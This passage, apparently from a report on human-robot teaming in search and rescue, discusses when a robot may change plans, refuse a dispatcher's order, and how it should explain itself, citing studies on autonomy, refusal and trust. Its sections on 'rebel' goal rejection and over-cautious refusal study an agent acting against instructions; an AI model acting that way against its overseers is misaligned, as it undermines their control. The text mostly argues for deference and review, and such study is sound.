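Here p is the probability that a person is in the garage, s is the probability that R would free them in time, and d is the expected number of extra deaths at the school if R arrives at minute 53 instead of minute 35. As an invented example, suppose s is 0.8 and d is 0.05. With a clear photograph, p is close to 1 and R should go to the garage. With the boiler, p might be 0.1, so p times s is 0.08, which is still slightly more than d, and R should still go to the garage. If a caller reports trapped children,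 d might rise to 0.5, and R should go to the school unless it is fairly sure about the person. R can estimate p and s better than the dispatcher, who can estimate d better, so neither can make the comparison well alone.

Both choices also risk a death, since the school may not be empty. If three robots detect the same heat source, each could follow this argument and leave its task, so someone who can see all three needs to stop two of them.

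R can reverse the turn by driving back, but it can't recover the time, and S may have left the school by then. Once R has started to free the person, stopping halfway could be more dangerous than finishing. The turn is therefore fairly easy to reverse until R reaches the garage at minute 5, and much harder afterwards.

Even if R chooses well, people will hold the dispatcher responsible if a child dies in the school, though R made the decision alone. The dispatcher hasn't approved the turn just by hearing R's explanation afterwards and replying "received". R should make clear whether it is reporting a decision or requesting one, and how long the dispatcher has to object. The team can avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing, before the mission, on when a robot may leave its task, because a person will then have approved the rule.

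### Asking first

The case for asking first is just as strong in most situations. One exchange may be enough to combine what R and the dispatcher know. The dispatcher can also prevent several robots from making the same change, and has to answer for the outcome. Few changes of plan are as urgent as R's, so a robot usually has time to wait for a reply.

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a drone spoken instructions such as to collect medicine from "the box" when there were several boxes. One version of the drone never asked questions, one asked about everything uncertain, and one asked only when the answer could change its plan. In real flights, the drone that never asked completed one of three tasks, while the other two versions completed all three. The selective version asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, and the version that asked about everything averaged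 2.7. In simulation, the drone that never asked succeeded in 71% of simple runs and 40% of complex ones, while the other two succeeded every time.

The selective drone chooses its questions by minimising their expected cost:

V(s) = min over U of [λ₁ + |U| × λ₂ + expected V(s′)]

Here s is the information the drone has, U is the set of items it asks about in one message, and s′ is the information it has after the reply. Each interruption carries a penalty of λ₁, and each item adds a penalty of λ₂. V is zero once only one plan remains possible. In the simulations, Fang and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 1.

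In an invented example, R should go to the garage unless another crew can get there in time (a 20% chance) or someone has confirmed casualties in the school (10%). Asking about both in one message takes 10 + 2 = 12 units of communication. Asking about the crew first, and about the school only if no crew is available, takes an average of 11 + 0.8 × 11 = 19.8 units, so R should ask both questions at once. R still has to report the collapsed bridge, but it doesn't need to ask about it because the answer wouldn't affect the decision to go to the garage.

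The formula counts the questions the drone asks but not the time it spends paused, waiting for answers. The method also treats the human's answers as correct. That is reasonable when the human knows which box contains the medicine, but a dispatcher with an outdated map could confidently give R a wrong answer.

A robot also needs someone who is free to reply. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, and also checked objects it had detected. In different ten-minute sessions, the robot sent no alerts, sent them according to fixed rules about slow progress, or used a learned policy based on how well it was likely to do alone and how much a person was likely to help.

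| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | None sent | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, the robot resumed progress an average of 11 seconds after an alert. This suggests that someone watching only one robot could answer R well within its two spare minutes, but a dispatcher in charge of dozens of units might not see the question in time.

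The robot in this study asked for help rather than permission. Under its policy, the robot tends not to ask when it can make good progress alone. R can drive to the garage alone, so a policy like this would probably seldom prompt it to ask. A rescue team would have to specify separately which decisions a person should make.

### Asking on the way

A robot can combine the two approaches by asking first and deciding for itself if no answer comes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) study how agents should hand decisions to people and take them back in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. They argue that an agent in a team shouldn't commit permanently to either deciding alone or waiting for a human. If the human can't reply, the agent's teammates are left waiting too.

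Their agents instead plan a sequence of steps. In their notation, A means the agent tries to decide, H means it hands the decision to a human, and D means it gains time by changing arrangements with the team. An agent following the sequence ADAH tries to decide, delays the joint activity, tries again and finally asks a human. R could use HDA, asking the dispatcher, telling S that it will be late, and deciding alone if the dispatcher hasn't replied by a deadline.

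Scerri and colleagues used the approach for more than six months in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group. The assistants decided thousands of times when to act alone, and often transferred control several times when a user didn't respond. Some users wanted to be sure they would make certain decisions themselves, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions. A dispatcher could similarly forbid robots to leave a confirmed casualty without approval.

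The outcome also depends on what R does while it waits for an answer. Suppose R asks at minute 0 and, if it then has to change direction, drives back to its starting point first. Each cell gives the minute when the person would be out if the dispatcher approved the rescue, and the minute when R would reach the school if the dispatcher refused.

| While waiting, R | Reply after 1 minute | Reply after 3 minutes |
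|---|---|---|
| Stands still | Person out at 14, or school at 36 | Person out at 16 (too late), or school at 38 |
| Takes the detour towards the school | Person out at 15, or school at 35 | Person out at 19 (too late), or school at 35 |
| Drives towards the garage | Person out at 13, or school at 37 | Person out at 13, or school at 41 |

If the reply takes longer than two minutes, the rescue is possible only if R is already driving towards the garage. If the dispatcher then refuses the change, R reaches the school two minutes later for every minute it spent driving the other way. R should therefore turn and ask at the same time: "I'm going to the garage. If you want me to turn back, tell me by minute 5." The dispatcher can still stop R, and the rescue can go ahead even if the radio fails.

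This works because R can turn back. If R had to cut through a wall that might be holding up a ceiling, it should normally wait for an answer before starting.

### Declining an instruction

The dispatcher may reply by ordering R to the school. If R continues to the garage, it is now refusing an instruction, which needs a stronger justification than changing plans before anyone has objected.

In *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues list several reasons why an agent might reject or change a goal a person has given it. It may know something the person doesn't, or have conflicting requests from two teammates. The goal may also be unethical, impossible, outside the limits of the task, or no longer safe to pursue. Their example closest to R's case is a delivery drone that sees a serious car crash and carries the driver to hospital. It then lacks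 the fuel to make its delivery, so it flies home.

The drone answers its operator's questions by explaining that it adopted a new goal, that it is programmed to prevent the loss of human life, that the injuries looked serious, and that it no longer had enough fuel for the delivery. This tells the operator why the goal changed and what happened to the old one, but not whether an ambulance was already on its way, which could have made the detour unnecessary.

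Dannenhauer and colleagues argue that an agent rejecting a goal should show, as far as it can, that it found no acceptable way to achieve the goal. Since the agent usually can't prove that no such way exists, they suggest letting the operator propose alternatives for it to examine. For example, the dispatcher might ask whether S could go to the garage instead, and R could check whether S would get there in time. They present these ideas as a research agenda and have not tested them in a working system.

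They also point out that operators who know an agent can change its goals may suspect a goal change whenever it behaves unexpectedly. In another example, a drone flies round a fire and later takes a short cut over water because it is low on fuel. An operator who can't see the fire might think the drone stopped to collect another package.

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) describes a simulation in which a robot can obey an order, flatly refuse it, explain a refusal, ask for clarification or suggest an alternative. Each request for clarification halves the random error in the robot's estimate of the risk. Removing compliance from the robot's options when the risk was high eliminated unsafe compliance. However, training methods designed for safety also made robots more prone to excessive caution, and a rescue robot that declines too many sound orders could also lead to deaths.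 R's offer to reach the school by minute 53 would count as a constructive refusal because it includes an alternative.

A good justification for breaking an order also refers to the rules that people expect the agent to follow. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, uses the term "justified agency" for an agent that follows society's norms and explains its actions in terms of them. Langley's example is a driver who speeds, runs red lights and even uses the pavement to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, while still taking care not to hit other cars. The driver then explains that saving a life took priority over traffic laws.

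R can likewise explain that it broke the rule about following its assignment because a rule about saving lives took priority. But the emergency excuses only what R has to do to save the person, so R must still keep S and the dispatcher informed if it has a working radio.

Langley expects that an agent that can explain its decisions and follow norms will need no further mechanism to justify itself, and suggests testing this hypothesis in simulators such as RoboCup Rescue. An experimenter would add each ability to an agent separately, then combine them and see whether its justifications were acceptable. They might not be if, for example, norms need richer explanations than ordinary goals do.

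Even a well-justified refusal becomes harder to defend once the dispatcher has heard R's reasons. Suppose R sends its heat reading, and the dispatcher replies that there is a boiler in the garage and repeats the order to go to the school. R now has no relevant information that the dispatcher lacks. They differ only in judgement, and the dispatcher has the authority to decide, so R should turn back and log its objection. But if R has sent a clear photograph of a person and the dispatcher repeats the order without mentioning it, the photograph may not have arrived. R should then ask for confirmation and keep driving towards the garage until it gets an answer or reaches the deadline.

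### Learning from an override

A dispatcher who overrules a robot can also change what it does in later cases. In the RoboCup Rescue system by Brameld and colleagues, a human trainer watches the command centre assign goals and corrects those that look wrong.

1. The trainer pauses the simulation and, if the mistake happened earlier, rewinds to that moment.
2. The trainer selects the person, building or road concerned and assigns a different goal.
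3. The system shows this case next to an older one that the existing rule handled correctly.
4. The trainer marks the differences that justify the new goal.
5. The system adds an exception with those differences as its conditions, and stores the case that prompted it.

These exceptions are called Ripple-Down Rules, and their inventors first used them to let pathologists teach a program to interpret blood tests. The old rule still applies wherever the exception doesn't. For example, the system at first assigns no goal for any human. When the trainer sees a buried fire brigade and marks "buried" as the relevant difference, the system creates a goal to dig out anyone buried. A separate set of rules ranks types of goal, for example placing rescuing people above scouting buildings.

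The trainer taught the system on a small test city, continued on the Kobe map, and then tried the combined rules on a map of Montreal.

| Map | Agents | Goals created | Rules the trainer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test city | 3 | 99 | Basic rules for buildings, roads, people and priorities |
| Kobe | 90 | 1,305 | Clear blocked roads where civilians are trapped |
| Montreal | 36 | 1,380 | None |

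Brameld and colleagues report that the system can handle at least ten times as many goals as its previous version. A few simple rules carried over to a new city, which is encouraging, but the researchers don't report how many civilians survived or compare the system with other teams. "None" for Montreal therefore means only that the trainer saw nothing to correct. The system also took one to ten seconds to respond, while the competition allows one second, and the tests simplified the radio problems that agents face in the competition.

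The differences the trainer marks determine what the system learns. Suppose the dispatcher was right about the boiler in the garage, and R's earlier, correct rescue involved a heat source in a house without a boiler. The two cases differ in both building type and the presence of a boiler. If the dispatcher marks the boiler, R will learn to check such readings with its camera first, but if the dispatcher marks the garage, R may learn to distrust heat readings in every garage.

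The system stores each exception with the case that prompted it, so it could later explain a choice by pointing to that case. Brameld and colleagues give this as a reason for using such rules, but they didn't test any explanations.

The trainer in their study sees only what the agents have observed, so an override may be based on missing information. If the dispatcher sent R to the school because the map showed an empty garage, but someone was trapped in the garage, a rule learned from that override would make R repeat the mistake in later rescues. R should obey the override straight away, but the team should not turn it into a rule until someone has looked inside the garage.

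## When to explain and how much to say

The dispatcher has to read R's message before agreeing with R or overruling it, and can't answer a caller or check on another robot while reading. R therefore has to decide whether an explanation is worth the dispatcher's attention, when to send it and how long to make it.

### What an interruption costs

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, give a rule for when a computer should interrupt someone about a new email. Their rule dates from 1999, but it suits robots too. In simplified form:

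net value of an alert = c × w − Σ p(F) × C(F)

Here c is the loss per minute while the message goes unread, and w is the expected time until the person would have looked anyway. F is each thing the person may be attending to, p(F) is the probability that they are attending to it, and C(F) is the loss from interrupting it. The computer should send the alert if the result is positive. STEAM's rule for messages between teammates uses a similar comparison.

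Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance the dispatcher is on an emergency call, when an interruption would do 12 units of harm, and a 30% chance they are free, when it would do 2. The expected harm of interrupting is 9 units. The dispatcher will next check R's status in 6 minutes. Waiting until then to report a small change of route would do 1 unit of harm per minute, or 6 in total, so R should hold that message. Waiting to report its turn to the garage would do 5 units per minute, or 30 in total, so R should report it at once.

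The loss isn't always constant. Horvitz and colleagues point out that news about a meeting is worth much more before the meeting than after it. R's message likewise loses much of its value at minute 5, when R reaches the garage and becomes harder to turn back.

A system can also hold a message until the person is free or a time limit runs out. *Intelligent Notification Systems*, a 2017 survey, calls this "bounded deferral" and describes a version in which users choose the limit in advance. A rescue team would need a different limit for each kind of message. News of a five-minute delay could wait until the dispatcher finishes a call, but news of R's turn could wait a minute or two at most.

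### Four occasions for an explanation

| Occasion | How R can recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Its next action differs from what the operator expects | R turns away from the school |
| Failure | It can't complete a task, or predicts that it won't | R can't be at the door at minute 10 |
| A change that affects others' plans | Somebody is relying on the old plan | S is waiting for R |
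| A direct question | Somebody asks | The dispatcher asks why R turned |

R can answer a question when it comes, but it has to recognise the other three occasions itself and explain unasked.

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors or being unable to do something, and asked whether and how the robot should communicate. People expected explanations more after errors and unexpected behaviour than after routine success.

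When a robot can predict a failure, it can explain before the failure happens. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people videos of a robot that packs gearbox parts. One version tried to pick up a screw, failed, and then named the step that had gone wrong. Another checked its assumptions as it worked and warned that it would fail, giving the cause, such as an empty screw bin. People rated the warnings as more timely and easier to understand. The warnings also contained better information, so timing alone may not explain the higher ratings. Still, R can predict at minute 0 that it will miss its appointment with S, so there is no reason for it to wait until minute 10 to report this.

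### A survey about a kitchen robot

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 students and academics about a robot that cleans a kitchen. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to load used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is near the table with the cups, but first goes to the dishwasher and opens it.

Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The fitted equation implies that about 42% of people who weren't surprised at all wanted an explanation, compared with 89% of those at the midpoint of the scale. These figures are rough, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people.

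Participants also rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation.

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

If R said "I'm driving to the garage", it would be giving only an action, and if it said "I'm supporting the rescue", it would be giving a high-level goal. The key fact is that there is a person in the garage. The lower scores for longer lists are consistent with Winikoff's finding that full explanations can do worse than no explanation.

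Wang and colleagues then wrote two algorithms for BDI robots. One detects when an explanation is needed:

1. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user expects to follow it.
2. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks each pair of consecutive actions in that plan.
3. If the later action isn't in the expected set, the robot marks it for explanation.
4. It adds that action to the set, so that it won't explain the same sequence again.

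The other algorithm chooses the content of the explanation. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current intention and the larger intentions above it. It then looks ahead for the next action that will change one of those conditions, and reports the conditions together with the actions up to and including that one. In the kitchen example, the condition is that the dishwasher is closed, and the actions are going to the dishwasher and opening it. R would report that there is someone in the garage and that it is going there to free them.

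This is a good short reason for the turn, but it leaves out the school and the new arrival time. The detection algorithm, as written, wouldn't even detect the turn, because it compares actions only within a plan. R's garage plan is an ordinary sequence of driving to the garage and freeing the person. The surprising step is the switch from the school plan to the garage plan. A designer could fix this by also comparing the last action of the old plan with the first action of the new one.

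Using past explanations to decide what to leave out is also risky in a rescue. A user who has heard why the robot opens the dishwasher first doesn't need to hear it again. But if R leaves a search to help a casualty twice in one day, the dispatcher needs to know both times, because each change leaves a different building unsearched.

The kitchen scenario also differs from a rescue because participants read about a single robot at their own pace, with nobody in danger, and knew what the robot had just done. A dispatcher looking at another part of the map when R turns feels no surprise, but may still send an ambulance over the bridge. In a rescue, then, the effect on other people's plans is a better trigger for an explanation than surprise. Wang and colleagues have built a working prototype of the algorithms but haven't tested it with users.

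### Explaining unasked or on request

The search and rescue experiment in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) doesn't support the claim that well-timed explanations improve team performance, although Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence.

Sixty people, mostly students, each worked with a robot in a damaged building in the video game Minecraft. They watched the robot's video feed and marked victims and structural changes on an outdated map. A researcher secretly controlled the robot and sent scripted messages. In each of two 20-minute missions, four blocked routes and four new openings led the robot to leave its planned route. Participants were split into four groups of 15, each with a different arrangement.

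- **Always explain:** the robot explained its departures from the plan unasked, and answered questions.
- **Explain if asked:** it explained only when the participant asked.
- **Trained to ask:** it behaved the same way, but the participant had started the training session by asking it a question. The researchers added this group because few people in pilot tests had asked for anything.
- **Never explain:** it reported its status but declined to give reasons.

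Chiou and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in victims correctly identified, map accuracy, trust or workload. The "always explain" group did mark the map more accurately than the group trained to ask (p = 0.020), but this was one of six possible comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct for that. Neither group differed significantly from the people who got no explanations. The training led people to ask for more status updates, but not for more reasons.

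The researchers also conclude that it worked best for the robot to give a moderate number of explanations and to volunteer information. This conclusion comes from a regression across all the teams, so it may reflect differences between people. They also counted only replies to "why" questions as explanations and grouped unprompted explanations with routine updates, so the regression can't show how many unprompted explanations are ideal. For team performance, the coefficients for volunteered information describe a curve with its lowest point in the middle, so they don't favour a moderate amount.

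Explanations may have made little difference because participants could usually see the rubble on the video feed and the robot had the same priorities as they did. R's dispatcher has no video and needs to know why R put one task before another. Chiou and colleagues suggest that explanations matter more when goals can conflict.

They also argue that explaining unasked makes less work for the person. To get an answer, a person has to realise what they need to know, put it into a question, send it, watch for the reply and take it in. If the robot volunteers the information, the person only has to watch for it and take it in. Judging by the pilot tests, a robot that waits for questions may also never get any. But a robot that volunteers everything makes people sort through messages they don't need. R can avoid both problems by sending a short reason unasked and keeping the details for anyone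 who asks.

### Showing status without interrupting

An operator can also read an agent's status from a display whenever they have time. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) extends the BDI programming language Can so that agents can support such a display and call for attention when necessary. The original language deleted a task when the agent could take no further steps, so nobody could tell whether the task had succeeded or failed. The extended version labels each task as pending, active, success or failure.

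It also estimates progress by dividing the agent's position in its current plan by the plan's length. This estimate can mislead because it counts steps instead of minutes. R's five steps are the goal, the plan, the detour, the door and the search. After R completed the detour, the display would show 60%, even if searching the rooms took another hour.

None of the four labels fits a deferred task. "Pending" comes closest, but it means that the agent hasn't started, so the dispatcher wouldn't learn that R had set out and turned away. R needs a fifth label, "deferred", and should state which event will end the delay.

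Designers write rules for matters that can't wait until someone looks at the display. Each rule gives the agent a task to adopt when it holds a particular belief. In one example, a delivery drone lands after its engine malfunctions. Once it believes that it has parked, it adopts the task of sending its position to a human teammate, who can then collect the drone. The same belief can trigger several rules, so when R believes that it has deferred the search, it could send one message to S and another to the dispatcher.

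### Adapting the style of explanation

People may find one explanation easier to use than another of about the same length. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, Kap (2022) tested whether an agent should adapt its explanation style to a human team leader.

Kap first looked for the explanation styles that suit a leader by asking 21 people to rank five styles. The participants lacked the rescue experience Kap had hoped for, because British search and rescue volunteers didn't respond to the invitation. When they imagined themselves as leader, they ranked feature attribution first on average in every situation. This style names the most important fact behind a decision, such as that a survivor is stuck. An agent that always used it wouldn't be adapting, so Kap had the agent alternate between the two highest-ranked styles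 for each situation. When it acted alone, it used feature attribution and contrastive explanations. When it gave or requested advice, it used feature attribution and statements of how confident it was.

In the main experiment, 46 students and recent graduates led a simulated rescue of 21 survivors. Half worked with this agent and half with one that chose styles at random.

| Measure | Adapted styles | Random styles | p |
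|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 7 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.016 |
| Understandability, 1 to 7 | 5.99 | 5.33 | 0.006 |
| Satisfaction with explanations, 1 to 7 | 5.87 | 5.07 | 0.046 |
| Survivors saved | 36.2% | 34.4% | 0.434 |
| Situation awareness, out of 100 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 0.46 |

People liked the adapted explanations better, but Kap could not conclude that they saved more survivors or understood the situation better. The experiment could have missed a real benefit because the awareness test was easy or because time limits made it impossible to save everyone. On the awareness test, someone who placed the robot at (15, 15) when it was at (30, 30) still got 6 points out of 10.

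The label "adaptive" also overstates what the agent did. It used two popular styles for each kind of decision, whoever was leading, while the other agent mixed in less popular ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using popular styles consistently than for adapting to a role. Participants most often named the robot's certainty as an influence on their answers and decisions, and many also named its time estimates. R's messages should include both when they could affect a decision.

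An agent can also adapt its explanations to the situation. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) describes an experiment with 72 people that compared a silent rescue robot with one that reported its actions, one that also gave reasons, and one that adjusted its messages to time pressure and relevance. There was no evidence that giving reasons increased workload. Only the robot that always gave reasons improved situation awareness compared with the silent one, and only when the person and robot depended heavily on each other. Cutting messages under time pressure therefore does not necessarily help.

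### Three messages from R

At minute 0, R sends the dispatcher one line:

> Garage first: person in rising water. Bridge down. School by minute 53. To turn me back, call by minute 5.

This message takes about 100 characters and gives the reason for the turn, a hazard that other vehicles need to avoid, the new arrival time and the deadline for objecting. R leaves out its comparison of the two routes because the dispatcher doesn't need it to act, and leaves out S because S gets a separate message. R also leaves out how sure it is, which is acceptable only because it has clearly detected a person. If R had only a faint heat reading, it would have to begin the message with "possible person".

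At minute 14, the dispatcher asks why R didn't search the school first. R can now send more:

> At minute 0 I estimated that the person in the garage had until minute 15. With the bridge down, I would have reached the school at minute 35, too late to come back for them. Nobody had confirmed casualties at the school, and I put known casualties first. The person in the garage has been out since minute 13. I'm on my way to the school, and S expects me by minute 53.

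R includes the bridge in this answer because it accounts for the 35 minutes. R leaves out facts that would have been the same either way, such as its charged battery. It also leaves out its sensor readings, which it can send if the dispatcher doubts that anyone was there.

After the mission, R adds an entry for the debriefing:

> At minute 0, I deferred the school search to free a person from the garage, because a known casualty in danger comes before a search with no confirmed casualties. I expected to have the person out at minute 13 and reach the school by minute 53. If I had gone to the school first, I would have arrived there at minute 35 but been too late for the person. I estimated that the person had 15 minutes left, but this was uncertain. The person was out at minute 13, and I reached the school at minute 53. I didn't ask whether another robot could take over the school search,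 and I have marked this for review.

A supervisor can use this entry to question the rule and the estimate, which now matters more than speed. R omits the deadline for objecting, which no longer applies. It also omits what it found in the school, because it couldn't have known that at minute 0 and including it would encourage people to judge the decision by how it happened to turn out. That finding belongs in the entry for the school search. An engineer can still read the full log, with every reading and message.

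### Twenty agents at once

*GURU* (2026) reports that one person could supervise 100 robots in field studies for DARPA, but their workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) reports that people in a study of drone searches estimated they could each manage about seven drones, or 7.54 with a program that suggested what to do next and 6.83 without it.

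Suppose an aftershock brings down the bridge, and twenty agents change their plans within a minute. If each sends one line that takes the dispatcher 15 seconds to read, the last message waits almost five minutes. If R's message is near the end, the dispatcher will have almost no time to stop R. If each agent sends a fuller explanation that takes 45 seconds to read, reading them all takes 15 minutes. A program at the dispatch centre could sort the messages before the dispatcher reads them.

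| Agents | What has changed | What the dispatcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | They are taking another road and will still meet their deadlines | One message: bridge down, 12 agents rerouted, longest delay 10 minutes |
| 4 | They are searching rooms in a different order | Nothing, but the change is in their logs |
| 3, including R | They have deferred tasks to help casualties | An immediate list with one line for each agent, most urgent first |
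| 1 | It has stopped and reports a fault | An immediate alert |

The three deferrals need separate lines because each leaves a different place unsearched, and the dispatcher may object to only one. The list should also give each casualty's position, so the dispatcher can tell whether several agents are heading for the same person.

Horvitz and colleagues extend their rule to grouped messages by adding up the value of each message and subtracting the disruption caused by one longer interruption. As an invented example, suppose an interruption takes 20 seconds of the dispatcher's time plus 5 seconds for each item, and news of a short delay saves 10 seconds. Sending one such message isn't worthwhile because it takes 25 seconds to save 10, but sending five together takes 45 seconds and saves 50.

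This calculation assumes that each message's value is independent of the others, and Horvitz and colleagues warn that it can overstate the value of a group of related messages. After one report that the bridge is down, eleven more add little unless they come from agents that saw it themselves. The grouped message should therefore state how many agents saw the bridge down.

The program also has to keep checking the messages it holds back. If one of the 12 rerouted agents meets another blocked road and will now miss an appointment, its delay no longer belongs in the group. The program should send the new arrival time straight away and delete the old one, so that the dispatcher doesn't have to work out which is current.

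## How explanations affect trust and team performance

A dispatcher who receives messages from twenty agents can't check them all and has to trust most of them. Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it raises that trust, but more trust in an agent doesn't necessarily improve the rescue, and may make it worse if the agent is wrong.

### Ability, integrity and warranted trust

Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. People base it on three judgements. Ability is skill at the task, integrity is honesty and adherence to a set of principles, and benevolence is the absence of selfish motives. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation*, use "integrity" more broadly, to include a robot's commitment to its team's goals.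 (Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation has the same main title.)

The dispatcher would doubt R's ability if it got stuck in mud on the way to the school, but may wonder whether R is still working for the team if it turns away from a school it could still reach. Putting off a person's request especially strains trust in the robot's integrity because the robot has chosen not to help, which makes it seem more responsible for the result than if it had broken down. The person also usually can't see the facts that justify the choice. R can prove its ability by driving well, but that doesn't show the dispatcher why it drove to the garage.

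Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the agent is. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) use "calibration" for the process of reaching that match. People who trust a robot too little watch it needlessly or take over its work, while those who trust it too much may let it do something unsafe.

An explanation can make operators trust a robot more without giving them better reason to. Suppose robots defer 100 tasks, 80 for good reasons and 20 by mistake, and a team tries two styles of explanation.

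| | Persuasive style | Checkable style |
|---|---|---|
| Justified deferrals the dispatcher accepts | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Mistaken deferrals the dispatcher accepts | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| All deferrals accepted | 95 | 78 |
| Wrong decisions by the dispatcher | 23 | 14 |

A trust questionnaire would probably favour the persuasive style, although it leads to more wrong decisions.

Experts can sometimes check an agent's decisions themselves. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers checked whether a software agent had identified the relevant aircraft and whether its plans suited them. They often found that the agents fell short of good air traffic control, and they adjusted their trust to match. People who are given less to check may misjudge how far to trust an agent. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*,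 Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) found that some explanations that lacked context gave people misplaced confidence.

### The firefighting game

The experiment by Webb and colleagues is unusually close to R's case. Thirty-eight people played a computer game in which they searched a burning building with a robot teammate. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others, and the robot was sometimes out of view. Halfway through, the robot declined to come to a fire that needed both of them because, out of the player's sight, it was helping another character leave the building.

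The robot told half the players "I'm busy." It told the other half that it couldn't come right then and had to help someone evacuate first. In both groups, the robot returned after 30 seconds and the rest of the game was the same. Players rated their trust in the robot at nine points during the game, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Mean trust | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
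| At the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust fell about equally in both groups at first. By the end, players who had received the reason had regained 98% of the lost trust, while the others had regained 51%. The final difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

A good reason therefore didn't prevent the initial drop in trust. If dispatchers react the same way, they will trust R least in the first few minutes after it turns, which is also when they can most easily order it back. The other group's partial recovery suggests that coming back and helping also restored some trust in the robot.

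A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provided weaker support. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the reason (from 70.59 to 64.24, p = 0.047) and by 5.79 points with it (from 72.20 to 66.41, p = 0.090). Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that the reason helped, because only the first drop was significant, but the two drops were almost the same size. They also compared each group's earlier and later scores with a test designed for two separate sets of people, although the same players gave both. The comparison between the groups at the end of the game doesn't have this problem.

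Ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose among players who got the reason and fell among the others. This is consistent with the reason restoring players' belief in the robot's integrity, but the paper reports no significance tests for these individual questions.

With 19 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The study also tested an easier case than R's. Its robot refused once and came back after a scripted 30 seconds, whereas R may reach the school 43 minutes late and might defer the search again. Players couldn't replace the robot or manage without it, because some fires required both the player and the robot.

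Besides the reason, the two messages also differed in whether they implied that the robot would come later. The words "right now" and "first" imply this, but "I'm busy" doesn't. Some of the benefit may have come from that implication. A third group, with a message such as "I can't come right now, but I'll help you next", would have separated its effect from that of the reason.

The stated reason was also always true, but the players couldn't check it. The same explanation would presumably have restored just as much trust if nobody had needed help to leave the building. The experiment is good evidence that giving a reason can repair trust, but it didn't test whether people can tell a good reason from a bad one.

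### Understanding without faster teamwork

Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) measured how explanations affect a team's work in an earlier experiment, reported in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*. They expected explanations to help people coordinate with an agent by making its behaviour easier to predict and by increasing trust in it.

The researchers used BlocksWorld for Teams (BW4T), a simulation in which players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order as fast as possible. Players can't see each other, and only one can be in a room at a time. They waste time if they search the same room or fetch the same block, so they have to coordinate by message.

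Sixteen people each played twice with a BDI agent, delivering six blocks each time. In both games the agent reported what it saw and did. In one game it also gave the goal behind each action, as in "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block." Half the players had this version first, to balance out any effect of practice.

| | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds |
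| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing", 1 to 7 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior", 1 to 7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Team's effectiveness as players rated it, 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Players who thought the amount of information was right | 15 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

In the study by Harbers and colleagues, explanations had no significant effect on speed (p = 0.95). Participants understood better what the agent was doing when it gave explanations (p = 0.030), but the differences in understanding its reasons and in rated effectiveness were not significant. The study did not measure trust, although half of its argument was about trust.

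They suggest several reasons for the result. Reading the explanations may have taken as much time as it saved. Many players assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, so they had little to learn from its reasons. Some lost time by confusing yellow with light green. The agent's goal was also usually obvious from its actions, unlike that of a robot that turns away from its assigned school. Finishing times varied by about 100 seconds from person to person, so an experiment with only 16 players could not reliably have detected a gain of half a minute.

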